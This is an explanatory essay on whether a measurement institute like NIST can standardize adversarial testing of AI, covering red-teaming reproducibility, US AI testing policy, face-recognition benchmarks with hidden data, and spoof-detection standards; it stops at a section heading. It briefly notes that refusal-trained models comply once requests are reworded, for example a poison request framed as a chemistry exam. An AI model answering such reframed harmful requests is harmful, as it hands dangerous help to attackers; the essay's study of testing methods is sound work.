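# Can a Measurement Institute Standardize Adversarial Testing of AI?

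## What a measurement institute does and why attack testing is hard for it

A national measurement institute is a public laboratory that maintains a country's units of measurement and develops reliable ways to measure things. Britain has the National Physical Laboratory, Germany has the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, and the United States has the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. These laboratories research measurement, calibrate other people's instruments, publish reference data and write test methods. They also supply reference materials, such as a steel sample of known composition that a foundry can use to check its own analysis. Most of them do not regulate anyone. The AI guidelines in NIST's *Super intelligence* are voluntary, as are the technical standards NIST helps draft.

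NIST has measured what would now count as AI for more than half a century. It started with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST has been substituting for AI since an executive order of September 2026.) Those evaluations mostly measured accuracy and robustness. Since 2023 governments have also wanted a way to test AI systems under attack by people or programs trying to make them fail, with results that can be compared between laboratories. Such a test has several parts, and some are much easier to specify in writing than others, so whether a measurement institute can standardize it has to be answered for each part.

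### Test methods, guidelines, benchmarks and certificates

A test method, in the full sense, is a written procedure precise enough that competent laboratories following it should get closely similar results. In April 2009 NIST released drafts of such tests for electronic voting machines for public comment. The federal guidelines then in preparation required a machine to work at temperatures from 5 to 40 °C and at relative humidity from 5 to 85 percent. A laboratory could check this in many ways, but the draft prescribed one series of steps for every laboratory, which included enclosing the machine in a test chamber and looking for malfunctions at specific temperatures and humidities. NIST meant the tests to replace a collection of proprietary laboratory techniques.

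NIST's role ended with the method. The US Election Assistance Commission, a separate federal agency, certifies that voting machines meet the requirements. State or local governments decide whether their machines need federal certification. NIST seldom certifies products itself (cryptographic modules are the main exception).

A guideline is looser than a test method. It gives advice on what to do and consider, and two organizations can follow it faithfully while running quite different tests. A benchmark programme gives every participant the same task, data and metric and publishes the scores, usually with no pass mark. NIST (2024) says in a list of questions and answers that in such programmes it customarily does not choose which systems to test, does not test products, and takes only what the owner submits. Participants can adjust their systems after seeing the results and resubmit them.

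### What the temperature chamber gets right

Suppose a laboratory heats the chamber to 40 °C, feeds the voting machine a thousand test ballots and counts how many it misreads. Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same people repeat the same test on the same machine under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the agreement when different people or laboratories test the same machine. Statisticians relate the two by splitting up the scatter in the results:

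σ²(reproducibility) = σ²(within a laboratory) + σ²(between laboratories)

The within-laboratory term is the repeatability variance. A good test method mainly reduces the between-laboratory variance. If the procedure specifies where the thermometer sits and how long the machine warms up before the count, much of the difference between laboratories disappears.

Uncertainty is the range within which the true value probably lies, and a laboratory reports it with the result. For example, a reading of 40 °C might mean a true value anywhere between 39.5 and 40.5 °C. Measurement validity is the degree to which a number measures what people say it measures. A ballot-counting machine could pass a test in every laboratory and still jam in a damp school gymnasium, so agreement between laboratories does not show that the test is valid.

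The chamber test works for reasons that don't apply when the test is an attacker. The requirement covers two quantities with stated limits, and a machine that works at the extremes and at a few points between them very likely works everywhere in the range. A temperature of 40 °C is also the same whatever the manufacturer has done to the machine and whoever operates the chamber.

### When the instrument is an attacker

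Adversarial testing is any testing in which the tester chooses inputs or actions to make the system fail. The simplest kind uses a static benchmark, a fixed set of test items given unchanged to every system, such as a list of five hundred harmful requests. Static benchmarks are convenient because any laboratory can run them, but developers can tune a product to the test so that its score rises more than its performance in use. This is known as vendor overfitting. Testing bodies therefore often keep sequestered data, which is test data that developers never see. Even these tests are subject to test drift, a change in what a score means as the data, the systems or the attackers change over time.

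In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and choose each move based on what they have seen so far. An adaptive attack is one they design or adjust for the particular system. Open-ended testing has no fixed list of attacks, so it relies on the tester's skill and has no natural end. The rules of engagement therefore set a stopping point, as well as limits on access, tools and the roles a tester may play. The usual summary number is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful.

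The first problem is repeatability. A tester who discovers that a chatbot will explain how to make a poison if the request looks like a chemistry exam will remember this in the next session, so the second session does not repeat the first. Using new testers avoids this, but then different people are doing the test. An automated attacker can restart from the same state, which helps a good deal, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the conversation can still go differently each time.

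A simple calculation shows why attack tests are hard to reproduce. Suppose a system has one serious flaw, and a strong team has a 10 percent chance of finding it on any given day, while a weak team has a 1 percent chance. If the days are independent, the chance that a team has not found the flaw after n days is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its daily chance of finding it. After ten days, the strong team has about a 65 percent chance of having found the flaw and the weak team about a 10 percent chance. The weak team would need about 105 days to reach the same probability as the strong team. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. The two teams test the same system under the same rules for the same ten days, yet they will often report opposite findings, and p cannot be determined from either report. The teams' skill is part of the variance between laboratories, and instructions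 about the test procedure will not remove it.

One successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed campaign shows only that the team did not find one in the time it had. A laboratory can put an error bar on the share of five hundred fixed requests that got through, but the error bar covers only chance variation among similar requests, not attacks nobody tried. Testers also cannot interpolate between the requests they tried, as they could between measurements at two temperatures. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up to work on advanced AI, points out that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords the request or adds text to it. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond even to the same request in different words.

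Validity is another difficulty. Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. Attack tests are usually meant to support claims about real attackers, so the testers have to resemble them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute noted that a testing organization may lack an attacker's time, resources or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation may be dangerous or unethical. It recommended compensating by giving the red team extra access to the model or cutting a complex task into pieces. This is sensible advice, but two laboratories will guess differently about how much extra access makes up for a year of preparation that the testers did not have, so a step that improves validity makes the results harder to reproduce. Fixing the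 list of attacks makes the results easier to reproduce but less valid, because the tests are then further from what a determined attacker would do.

### The mandate of 2023

On October 30, 2023, President Biden gave NIST 270 days to establish guidelines, including procedures and processes, for developers to use in red-teaming tests. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems, terms that would also suit a physical test in a temperature chamber. The order also required companies developing the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government, based on NIST's guidance once it was available. Until then, they had to report any red-team testing they had done in certain areas, including biological weapons and the discovery of software vulnerabilities. NIST's voluntary guidelines would therefore shape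 the content of compulsory reports, which is closer to regulation than NIST usually comes.

The order defined AI red teaming broadly as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and mentioned red teams using adversarial methods only as the most common way to do it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, noted that red teaming in computer security traditionally means imitating an attack, which the order did not necessarily require. Under that definition, a company could have run a static benchmark and called it red teaming.

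The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024. NIST finished reports on generative AI, secure software development and AI standards under the same order, but it completed less on red teaming. On the day of the deadline, it released a first draft of the misuse guideline and Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system's performance. Earlier that year it had launched a public challenge on generative AI and a research programme, ARIA, which included red teaming as one of its levels of testing. On a page tracking its work under the order, NIST changed "will develop" to "is developing guidelines for AI evaluation and red-teaming".

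NIST (2025) released a second draft of the misuse guideline on January 15, 2025, and invited comments until March 15. Five days later, the new administration withdrew the order, which NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* now lists as "Rescinded 1/20/2025". NIST's 2026 announcements include documents on the statistics of AI evaluation and on incident response, and a November draft on measuring how much AI raises people's abilities, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's listed announcements include neither a final version of the misuse guideline nor a separate red-teaming guideline.

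So the second draft is the nearest thing to a product of the red-teaming mandate, but only one of its twenty practices is about red teaming, and that practice covers only safeguards against deliberate misuse. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended that developers choose testers for their independence and ability to succeed, give them a clearly defined task and a performance metric, tell them at least as much about the model as an attacker would know, and compare their time and resources with a real attacker's. The developer should then record the team's goal, composition, expertise, resources, access and time. These recommendations would make red-team reports easier to interpret, but they are not a test method, since a developer would still have to decide how many people to use, for how long, when to stop and what result is good enough.

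For ordinary tests of what a model can do, the institute wanted a description "in enough detail to reproduce it", but for red teaming it wanted a high-level summary of the results. There may be a good reason for this, since a full account of a successful attack would also show others how to carry it out. Still, the drafters seem not to have expected a second laboratory to repeat the exercise.

On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's tasks, which include guidelines on the security of AI systems, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The list does not include a red-teaming guideline.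 The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the list almost word for word. Most of the centre's published work appeared under the name CAISI.

The centre's small budget limits how much skilled attacking it can pay for. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in November it had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If they are right, this matters for measurement too, because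 much of a measurement institute's value comes from being neutral and publishing its results. A bill to establish the centre in law passed a House committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Five things an institute could standardize

In the chamber test, a good written procedure is nearly enough to standardize the whole test. Any trained technician can run it, counting misread ballots takes no judgement, the report is a form to fill in, and the results agree. When the instrument is an attacker, achieving one of these properties doesn't ensure the others, so an institute might manage only some of them.

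1. The procedure: which version of the system the testers attack, what access, tools and time they have, which steps they must take, and when they stop.
2. The testers: their qualifications, their independence and the size of the team, or else the use of one attacking program in every laboratory. An institute could also check a team as a foundry checks its instruments, by handing it a practice system with planted flaws, although skill at finding planted flaws may not carry over to flaws nobody knows about.
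3. The scoring: what counts as a success, who or what decides, and whether a break that took ten minutes counts the same as one that took a month.
4. The report: what the laboratory must disclose about the team, the effort, the attacks and the failures, so that a stranger can tell what a "pass" was worth.
5. The result: whether two laboratories that test the same system reach the same finding. An institute cannot bring this about by writing it into a document. It has to give several laboratories the same system and see whether they agree.

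## Face recognition: a benchmark with hidden photographs

Face recognition is much easier to test than resistance to attack, because photographs don't change as algorithms improve. NIST has been able to use the same task, software interface, scoring and report format for every developer. It also keeps the photographs secret, which is the obvious remedy for vendor overfitting. Twenty years of face tests provide evidence of how much of the problem secrecy solves.

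### From FERET to continuous testing

In the 1990s the US government's FERET (Face Recognition Technology) programme sponsored research on algorithms for security, intelligence and police work, and collected a database of faces to measure progress. In 2000 the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) began comparing commercial systems on one standardized database. The 2002 round required systems to be fully automatic. By 2006, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, the test used sequestered data, which was withheld from developers.

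These rounds were large and slow. The 2013 round began in July 2012, and NIST published its report on searching databases in 2014. Testing has been continuous since February 2017, when NIST opened a permanent test of one-to-one verification, in which an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. A year later it restarted the one-to-many test, in which an algorithm searches a database for a face. According to *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), developers can submit a new algorithm at any time, but no more than once every four months, and NIST posts results on the web within a few weeks.

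In 2023 NIST renamed its recognition tests the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and moved tests of other kinds of image analysis to a sister programme, as the trade news site Biometric Update reported in *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. In October 2026 NIST set a new minimum one-to-one accuracy for newcomers to the one-to-many test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). Computing cost may be one reason, since NIST had earlier suspended one of its largest search tests because it was too expensive to run.

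### One submission, step by step

A company entering the one-to-many test trains an algorithm on photographs it chooses and does not have to disclose. It then packages the algorithm as a compiled library, a file that other people can run but cannot easily read. The library has to work behind a C++ interface that NIST specifies, so NIST can run any company's code with the same program. Entry is free, although fitting an algorithm to the interface takes some engineering. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST does not train or refine the algorithm, so the version under test stays fixed.

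NIST's computers first build a gallery, the database to be searched. The library turns each gallery photograph into a template, a compact block of data describing the face. The largest mugshot gallery in regular use holds one photograph of each of 12 million people. NIST then feeds in the search photographs. A mated search uses a different photograph of someone in the gallery, and a non-mated search uses a photograph of someone who is not in it. For every search, the library returns a list of candidates, each with a similarity score.

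A candidate counts only if its score reaches a threshold, T. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines the two error rates in these terms:

False negative identification rate, FNIR(T) = mated searches that fail to return the right person with a score of at least T ÷ all mated searches

False positive identification rate, FPIR(T) = non-mated searches that return anybody with a score of at least T ÷ all non-mated searches

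The first is the miss rate and the second is the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. The scores have no common unit (one developer's may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000), so the same T can't be used to compare different developers' algorithms. NIST compares them at the same false alarm rate, for example one per thousand non-mated searches, and counts the misses each one makes. In a police investigation, somebody will look through the candidates anyway, so NIST uses no threshold and counts how often the right person is not first on the list, which is the rank-one miss rate.

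The choice of threshold greatly affects the miss rate. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, report that one Microsoft algorithm had a rank-one miss rate of 0.45 percent in a gallery of 12 million people. When they allowed only one false alarm per thousand searches for people not in the gallery, the same algorithm missed 15.8 percent, often because the right person was at the top of the list with a score too low to count. Microsoft also lost its lead at this threshold to an algorithm that missed 10.7 percent.

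An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups of people, because a working system normally uses one threshold for everybody. In one example from NIST's slides, East Asian women set off false alarms about 200 times as often as East European women. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a false match, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

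NIST publishes the error rates under the developers' names, in tables that anyone can sort. With a frozen library and a fixed set of photographs, a second run should give almost exactly the same error rates, so repeatability is hardly a problem. Agreement between laboratories is harder to establish. Only NIST holds the photographs, so no other laboratory can run the same test, and outsiders have to trust that NIST ran it correctly.

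The photographs stay secret because companies send their software to NIST. A company that ran the searches on its own servers would receive the test photographs and could keep them. Hidden data are therefore harder to protect when a developer offers its system only over the internet, as many AI companies do. Even so, a 2026 programme applies the same idea to AI models by testing them on blind data.

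### Twenty times fewer misses

The 2018 test covered 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university, and its main dataset held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. NIST (2018) announced that between 2014 and 2018, face recognition software had become 20 times better at searching a database. About 0.2 percent of searches failed in the 2018 test, compared with 4 percent in the 2014 report and 5 percent in 2010.

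Grother and colleagues could make this comparison because they repeated the earlier test exactly, with a gallery of 1.6 million people. They compared the best algorithm from October 2013 with the best from June 2018 on three measures:

| What counts as a miss | Best in 2013 | Best in 2018 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19 times |
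| Right person not first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18 times |
| Right person below the threshold, at one false alarm per 1,000 non-mated searches | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6 times |

So the twentyfold figure applies to a detective with time to look through a list. A licensing office that searches tens of thousands of photographs a day and can check only a few alarms would have seen a sixfold improvement, which is still very large for less than five years.

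A hidden set is especially useful for comparisons like this. The old mugshots were as hard to match in 2018 as in 2013, so the fall in misses measures a change in the software. A list of attacks from 2013 would have been a much worse measure in 2018, because developers would have had five years to fix those weaknesses and attackers would have found others.

The tests' contribution to this progress is less clear. Grother and colleagues write that NIST's evaluations "have fostered improvements in the state of the art", but they attribute the gains to developers replacing older methods with deep convolutional neural networks, a kind of machine learning that was improving image recognition generally. Error rates would probably have fallen a long way without NIST. The tests more clearly helped buyers. In a given scenario, some algorithms missed a few tenths of a percent of matches and others missed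 more than half, which a customer could hardly have learned from the sales literature.

Accuracy has continued to improve since then. In February 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in the 12-million mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. By March 2026 the one-to-one test included more than 350 algorithms. A new entry from the company Iris ID ranked 112th in its best category, a comparison of border-crossing photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that it still missed only about 1.1 percent of true matches when the threshold allowed one false match per million comparisons.

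IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in every mugshot category of the one-to-many test and in matching border photographs to visa photographs, the latter with over 40 percent fewer errors than its own 2025 entry. By then the gaps between vendors were narrowing, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*. A month later TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, reached the top group, Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*. A benchmark that is open to anyone and hides its data gives unknown companies a valuable way to prove themselves.

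Vendors sometimes claim more than NIST has measured. IDEMIA Public Security told customers that its fairness result meant they could be confident of complying with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". NIST measured error rates on several sets of photographs. It did not assess legal compliance, and its reports carry a disclaimer that naming a product implies no recommendation or endorsement. The entries are also prototypes from research laboratories, so buyers need to check whether the version on sale is the one NIST tested. Accuracy can differ greatly between one company's algorithms. Grother and colleagues mention one NEC algorithm that prepared templates much faster than another but made twenty times as many misses.

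### Luck and tuning

With hundreds of entries, somebody will come first partly by luck. Suppose fifty developers submit equally good algorithms, each with a true miss rate of 0.3 percent, and each algorithm gets 100,000 independent trials. On average each will make 300 misses. The standard error of the measured miss rate is

√(0.003 × 0.997 ÷ 100,000) ≈ 0.00017, or 0.017 percentage points,

which is about 17 misses. The best of fifty independent results lies on average about 2.25 standard errors from the mean, so the expected winning score is

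0.3 − 2.25 × 0.017 ≈ 0.26 percent.

The winner could claim 13 percent fewer misses than the average competitor without being any better. With only 1,000 trials each, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one of the fifty competitors made no mistakes. With ten million trials, the winner's miss rate would be about 0.296 percent, too close to the average to matter. A large test set therefore removes most of the effect of luck.

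In the real tests, unlike this example, all the algorithms search for the same people. A blurred photograph therefore tends to hurt them all, and chance produces smaller gaps between them than the calculation suggests. But error rates are now so low that even a big test produces few misses to count. The lowest miss rate in NIST's 2019 results was 0.038 percent, or 58 misses in 154,549 searches. Chance alone could easily move that count by eight in either direction, so close rankings at the top deserve little weight.

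Developers can also benefit from chance by submitting repeatedly. The four-month rule has allowed each developer about thirty entries in the one-to-one test since 2017. A company that submitted thirty equally good versions and advertised the best would gain about two standard errors, or 0.035 percentage points in the example above. If it could submit a new version every hour, it could keep the small changes that happened to raise its score and gradually fit the algorithm to the hidden photographs without seeing them. NIST introduced continuous testing to suit developers' schedules, but the limit on submissions also protects the secrecy of the data.

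Tuning is a different problem, and neither the secrecy nor the size of the test set solves it. NIST describes each set of photographs in its reports and shows sample images, so a developer can collect a million similar police photographs and train on those. Suppose this cuts the algorithm's miss rate on mugshots from 0.3 to 0.2 percent but leaves its miss rate on security-camera footage at 20 percent. The improvement on mugshots is real and would show up on any hidden set of mugshots, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to search security footage.

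The gap between a test score and performance in use therefore has two parts:

measured miss rate − miss rate in use = (true rate on the tested kind of photograph − true rate on the photographs in use) + chance error

The chance error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of trials. The term in parentheses does not depend on n, so adding more mugshots would not change it. Whether this kind of tuning counts as overfitting depends on the customer, and for a police force that searches mugshots, it makes the product better.

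### Do developers tune to NIST's photographs?

Developers' rankings change from one test set to another, as they would if developers concentrated on particular sets. In the February 2023 results, Idemia led on the 12-million mugshot test, CloudWalk on visa, kiosk and profile photographs, and SenseTime on webcam images. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk at NIST, Klare (2025) of the vendor ROC pointed out that only two vendors were in the top ten on all seven one-to-one datasets.

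Developers also have an incentive to specialize. The one-to-one table is sorted by default by error rate on the visa-border set, which compares visa photographs with border-crossing photographs. Klare observed that most people treat this order as the overall ranking. One vendor had the second-lowest average error across all the datasets but appeared fifth in the default order. A developer with limited time would therefore benefit from working on visa-border photographs first.

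But the changes in rank are mostly modest. Out of more than 350 entries, ROC's own 2026 algorithm came fourth on mugshots and 14th on visa photographs with the head turned at least 45 degrees. An algorithm from the identity company Entrust rose from 289th to 178th on the visa-border set, the default column, in January 2026. It ranked between 131st and 181st on three other sets, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*, so it looks more like a middling algorithm than one tuned to the default column. Small differences in skill or luck are also enough to move a company several places when the leaders' error rates are nearly equal.

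Harmless specialization would produce the same pattern. A company whose customers run airports will have more border photographs to train on and will care more about them. Nobody outside the companies can check which explanation is correct, because the companies do not disclose their training data.

A better test for overfitting would be to surprise the developers. NIST came close in December 2020, when it added photographs from registered-traveller kiosks that nobody had originally intended for face recognition. Grother and colleagues found that even the more accurate algorithms often missed more than 20 percent of these faces, while the best missed close to 0.1 percent of mugshots. A mugshot score is therefore a poor guide to performance on other photographs. But the gap does not prove that developers had tuned their products to mugshots, because the kiosk images were also much harder,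 with faces cut off at the edge and heads tilted down. Separating the two explanations would take a new set of equally difficult photographs from a source that developers did not know about.

So the rankings give good evidence that accuracy depends on the kind of photograph, but only weak evidence that developers exploit the test. The "wild" photographs in one of NIST's older sets came from the internet. NIST acknowledged that they were "not truly sequestered", although developers did not know which ones it had chosen. A company that trained on large numbers of web images might have used some of them by accident.

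### Photographs outside the test

Some vendors have complained that the test leaves out their main use. Dean Nicolls, the marketing chief of Oosto, which sells face recognition for video surveillance, argued that even NIST's "wild" photographs were fairly clear and well lit, with the camera generally at face level. According to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*, Nicolls also said the test did not measure whether software could pick somebody out of a crowd, or how well it handled extreme angles and poor video cameras. Another vendor, FaceTec, complained that NIST used only two-dimensional images and so could not assess three-dimensional systems such as its own or Apple's Face ID. Both companies stood to gain if buyers looked beyond the rankings, but their descriptions of the test were largely fair.

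NIST had never claimed to cover these uses. Grother and colleagues excluded recognizing people in video, automated border gates, and the accuracy of human examiners from the scope of their 2018 report. They did include 90,000 faces cropped from surveillance-style video, but these were a small part of the test. Spoofing, in which somebody shows the camera a mask or a picture of another person, requires a separate kind of test.

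NIST studied face recognition in video separately, in the *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* of 2015 and 2016. It used six video datasets, mostly sequestered, of people who were not cooperating and were mostly unaware of the cameras, in scenes that included a sports arena and passengers boarding. The charge that NIST ignored surveillance is therefore wrong, but FIVE did not become a continuous test like the others. In 2025 Klare urged NIST to add FIVE's data to the ongoing benchmarks. Unless NIST does so, a buyer in 2026 can look up this year's mugshot results but has to rely on a ten-year-old study for surveillance video. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower than in controlled settings, and harder to measure.

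Besides surveillance, another gap is identity verification. Many banks and other businesses verify customers by comparing a selfie with a photograph of an identity card, and Klare's answer to the question of who does this most accurately was "No one knows!" This is probably because NIST tests mostly on photographs that government agencies already hold, such as mugshots and visa applications. A testing body that depends on hidden data can test only what others will give it in large quantities. Klare suggested that the Internal Revenue Service and other agencies with selfie checks might supply some of their photographs.

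### How a hidden set wears out

By April 2025 the best error rates on one-to-one mugshots had hardly changed in three years, according to Klare. Over the same period, error rates had fallen by a factor of more than three on photographs with the head turned more than 45 degrees, and by a factor of about 1.5 on visa-border photographs. Face recognition was still improving, but the mugshot test could no longer measure the improvement. This is saturation, where nearly all the items in a test are too easy for the best systems and the rest may be impossible.

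Some of the remaining mistakes come from problems with the test itself. When NIST inspected the misses in 2019, it found injured faces and people who had aged many years between photographs, which are fair challenges. It also found wrong identity labels, profile views in a set meant to be frontal, and pictures of things that were not faces. Correcting for such errors lowered one NEC algorithm's rank-one miss rate from 0.31 percent to 0.13 percent, so more than half of its apparent misses were faults in the data. In March 2020 NIST reported removing unsuitable images, including tattoos of faces and photographs hanging on walls, and the miss rates of all the algorithms fell. The software had not changed, so the fall was entirely test drift. Outsiders could not have found these errors themselves, which is a drawback of keeping the photographs secret.

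Other changes happen outside the laboratory. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, people started wearing masks, and NIST's existing photographs no longer resembled the faces at an airport. NIST used software to draw masks on the old photographs, and by November 2020 it had results for 152 algorithms. This was quick and sensible, though a digital mask only approximates a real one.

Instead of replacing an old set, NIST can make it harder by allowing fewer false matches. The one-to-one test usually allows one per million comparisons, or one per hundred thousand for some sets. Klare proposed lowering the limit to one in ten million or one in a hundred million, because the top algorithms still differed clearly in one-to-many searches of mugshots, which require much stricter matching. But at one in a hundred million, NIST would need ten billion comparisons between different people to see about a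 hundred false matches, and a few mislabelled pairs could distort the result.

New photographs are the more thorough solution. NIST has added several sets to keep the test difficult, and it has kept the mugshots so that results can be compared over time. Klare also asked NIST to study the remaining errors and share its findings with vendors. If ten excellent algorithms all reject the same pair of photographs, the label that says they match may well be wrong. Sharing the findings would help developers fix real weaknesses, but it would also reveal more about the hidden photographs.

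## Fake faces and fingerprints: test methods for known kinds of attack

A face recognition algorithm that almost never confuses two people may still accept a printed photograph in place of the person it shows. This kind of spoofing is formally called a presentation attack, and it can also involve a silicone mask or a moulded fingerprint. The attacker may want to impersonate someone, for example to get into a bank account, or to avoid being recognized, for example at a casino. Presentation attack detection, which vendors often call liveness detection, is software or hardware designed to tell fakes from live people.

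Attacks with fake faces and fingerprints are easier to standardize than most. A fake finger is made from a recipe, so a second laboratory can buy the same latex and make another. Standardization is still difficult because there are many recipes and an attacker needs only one that works.

### A separate error rate for each recipe

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 30107-3, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2017 and revised in 2023. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), sorts fakes into "species", or types. All the fakes of one type share a production method, as latex copies of twenty people's fingers would. The laboratory declares which types it will use, presents each a set number of times, and also has genuine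 users try the system. It then calculates two error rates:

Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attacks of one type that the system accepts as genuine ÷ all attacks of that type

Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = genuine attempts that the system rejects as attacks ÷ all genuine attempts

Both error rates are necessary, because a detector that rejected everybody would never miss a fake. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) lists one fingerprint reader that missed 0.4 percent of fakes but rejected 18.4 percent of live fingers. The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure for complete systems, which sums the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine users rejected. According to the vendor ID R&D, this will make it harder to certify a product as secure without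 revealing how many customers it turns away.

The standard calculates APCER separately for each type because an average can be badly misleading. ISO/IEC give an example with two systems and ten types of attack:

| | Missed, types 1 to 9 | Missed, type 10 | Average missed | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| System 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but once attackers learned of the tenth type, they could defeat it every time. It would be the better choice only if something prevented them from using that type.

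The average miss rate is Σ wᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the miss rate for attack type i and wᵢ is that type's share of the attempts. The laboratory chooses the weights during the test, but attackers choose their own afterwards, and a sensible attacker uses only the type with the highest miss rate. That rate is therefore the most useful single number, since no mixture of the same attacks can succeed more often. The standard's summary figure is the APCER of the most successful type within a given "attack potential", meaning a given level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation.

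Real products show the same pattern, though less strongly. Micheletto and colleagues report that the best fingerprint reader in a 2017 competition missed 1.62 percent of fakes overall but 10 percent of those made from Play-Doh. In 2015, a reader that missed 6.29 percent of fakes overall missed 28 percent of the Play-Doh ones.

According to ISO/IEC, current materials alone could yield tens of thousands of types of fake finger, because age, thickness and moisture all affect the outcome. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results still would not apply to new materials. Many products also use extra sensors, so a laboratory often can't replay stored images and has to present a fake each time, which makes the results depend partly on the tester's skill. The standard standardizes the vocabulary, the scoring and much of the report, but ISO/IEC warn that error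 rates "are not necessarily reproducible by different test laboratories".

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

NIST used archived images, so its results did not depend on how a tester presented each attack. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 genuine presentations, nearly all of them still photographs. As in NIST's face recognition tests, the developers never saw the images. NIST used all nine types of attack to test for evasion and five of them to test for impersonation. Only 27 of the algorithms were tested for evasion.

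For each algorithm, NIST set the threshold so that 1 percent of genuine images raised a false alarm, and then counted the attacks that got through. The results for impersonation were:

| Type of attack | Images | Missed by the best algorithm | Missed by the tenth-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or tablet screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the frame and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% |
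| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 59% |

Several developers had more or less solved the detection of printed photographs, but almost none of those tested could reliably detect type 4 attacks. To catch 99 percent of type 4 attacks, the best algorithm also had to flag 20 percent of genuine users. When the task was to detect evasion, the best algorithm missed 62 percent of type 4 attacks. The rankings also changed with the type of attack. An algorithm from ID R&D missed none of the ordinary photographs and screens but missed 42 percent of type 4 and 7 attacks, so a buyer who looked only at the photograph results would not have known about this weakness.

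An algorithm from Alice Biometrics was among the four that missed none of the ordinary photographs and screens, but it dropped out of the top ten on the zoomed photographs, in which the frame and the attacker's hands were out of view. It had probably learned to recognize somebody holding up a picture, a cue that disappears when the attacker moves closer to the camera. Even a hidden test set would not have revealed this without the zoomed images.

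NIST's error bars can understate the uncertainty. NIST reports the best result for silicone masks as "0 ± 0" because it estimated the uncertainty by resampling the scores, and resampling a set with no misses always gives no misses. An algorithm with a true miss rate of 1 percent would still get through 207 independent images without a miss about one time in eight. The images are probably not independent if many of them show the same few masks.

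NIST originally intended to keep all nine types secret, to encourage broad defences and discourage developers from tuning their software to specific attacks. After seeing the results, it named three types that several developers could detect well and left the other six unnamed. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means the public report doesn't identify the attacks that work, only those that mostly fail. For example, a bank can learn that its supplier's software misses half of the type 4 attacks without learning what type 4 is. All nine types were already publicly known, so the evaluation tested known attacks even though developers did not know which ones to expect.

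### Fingers made of something new

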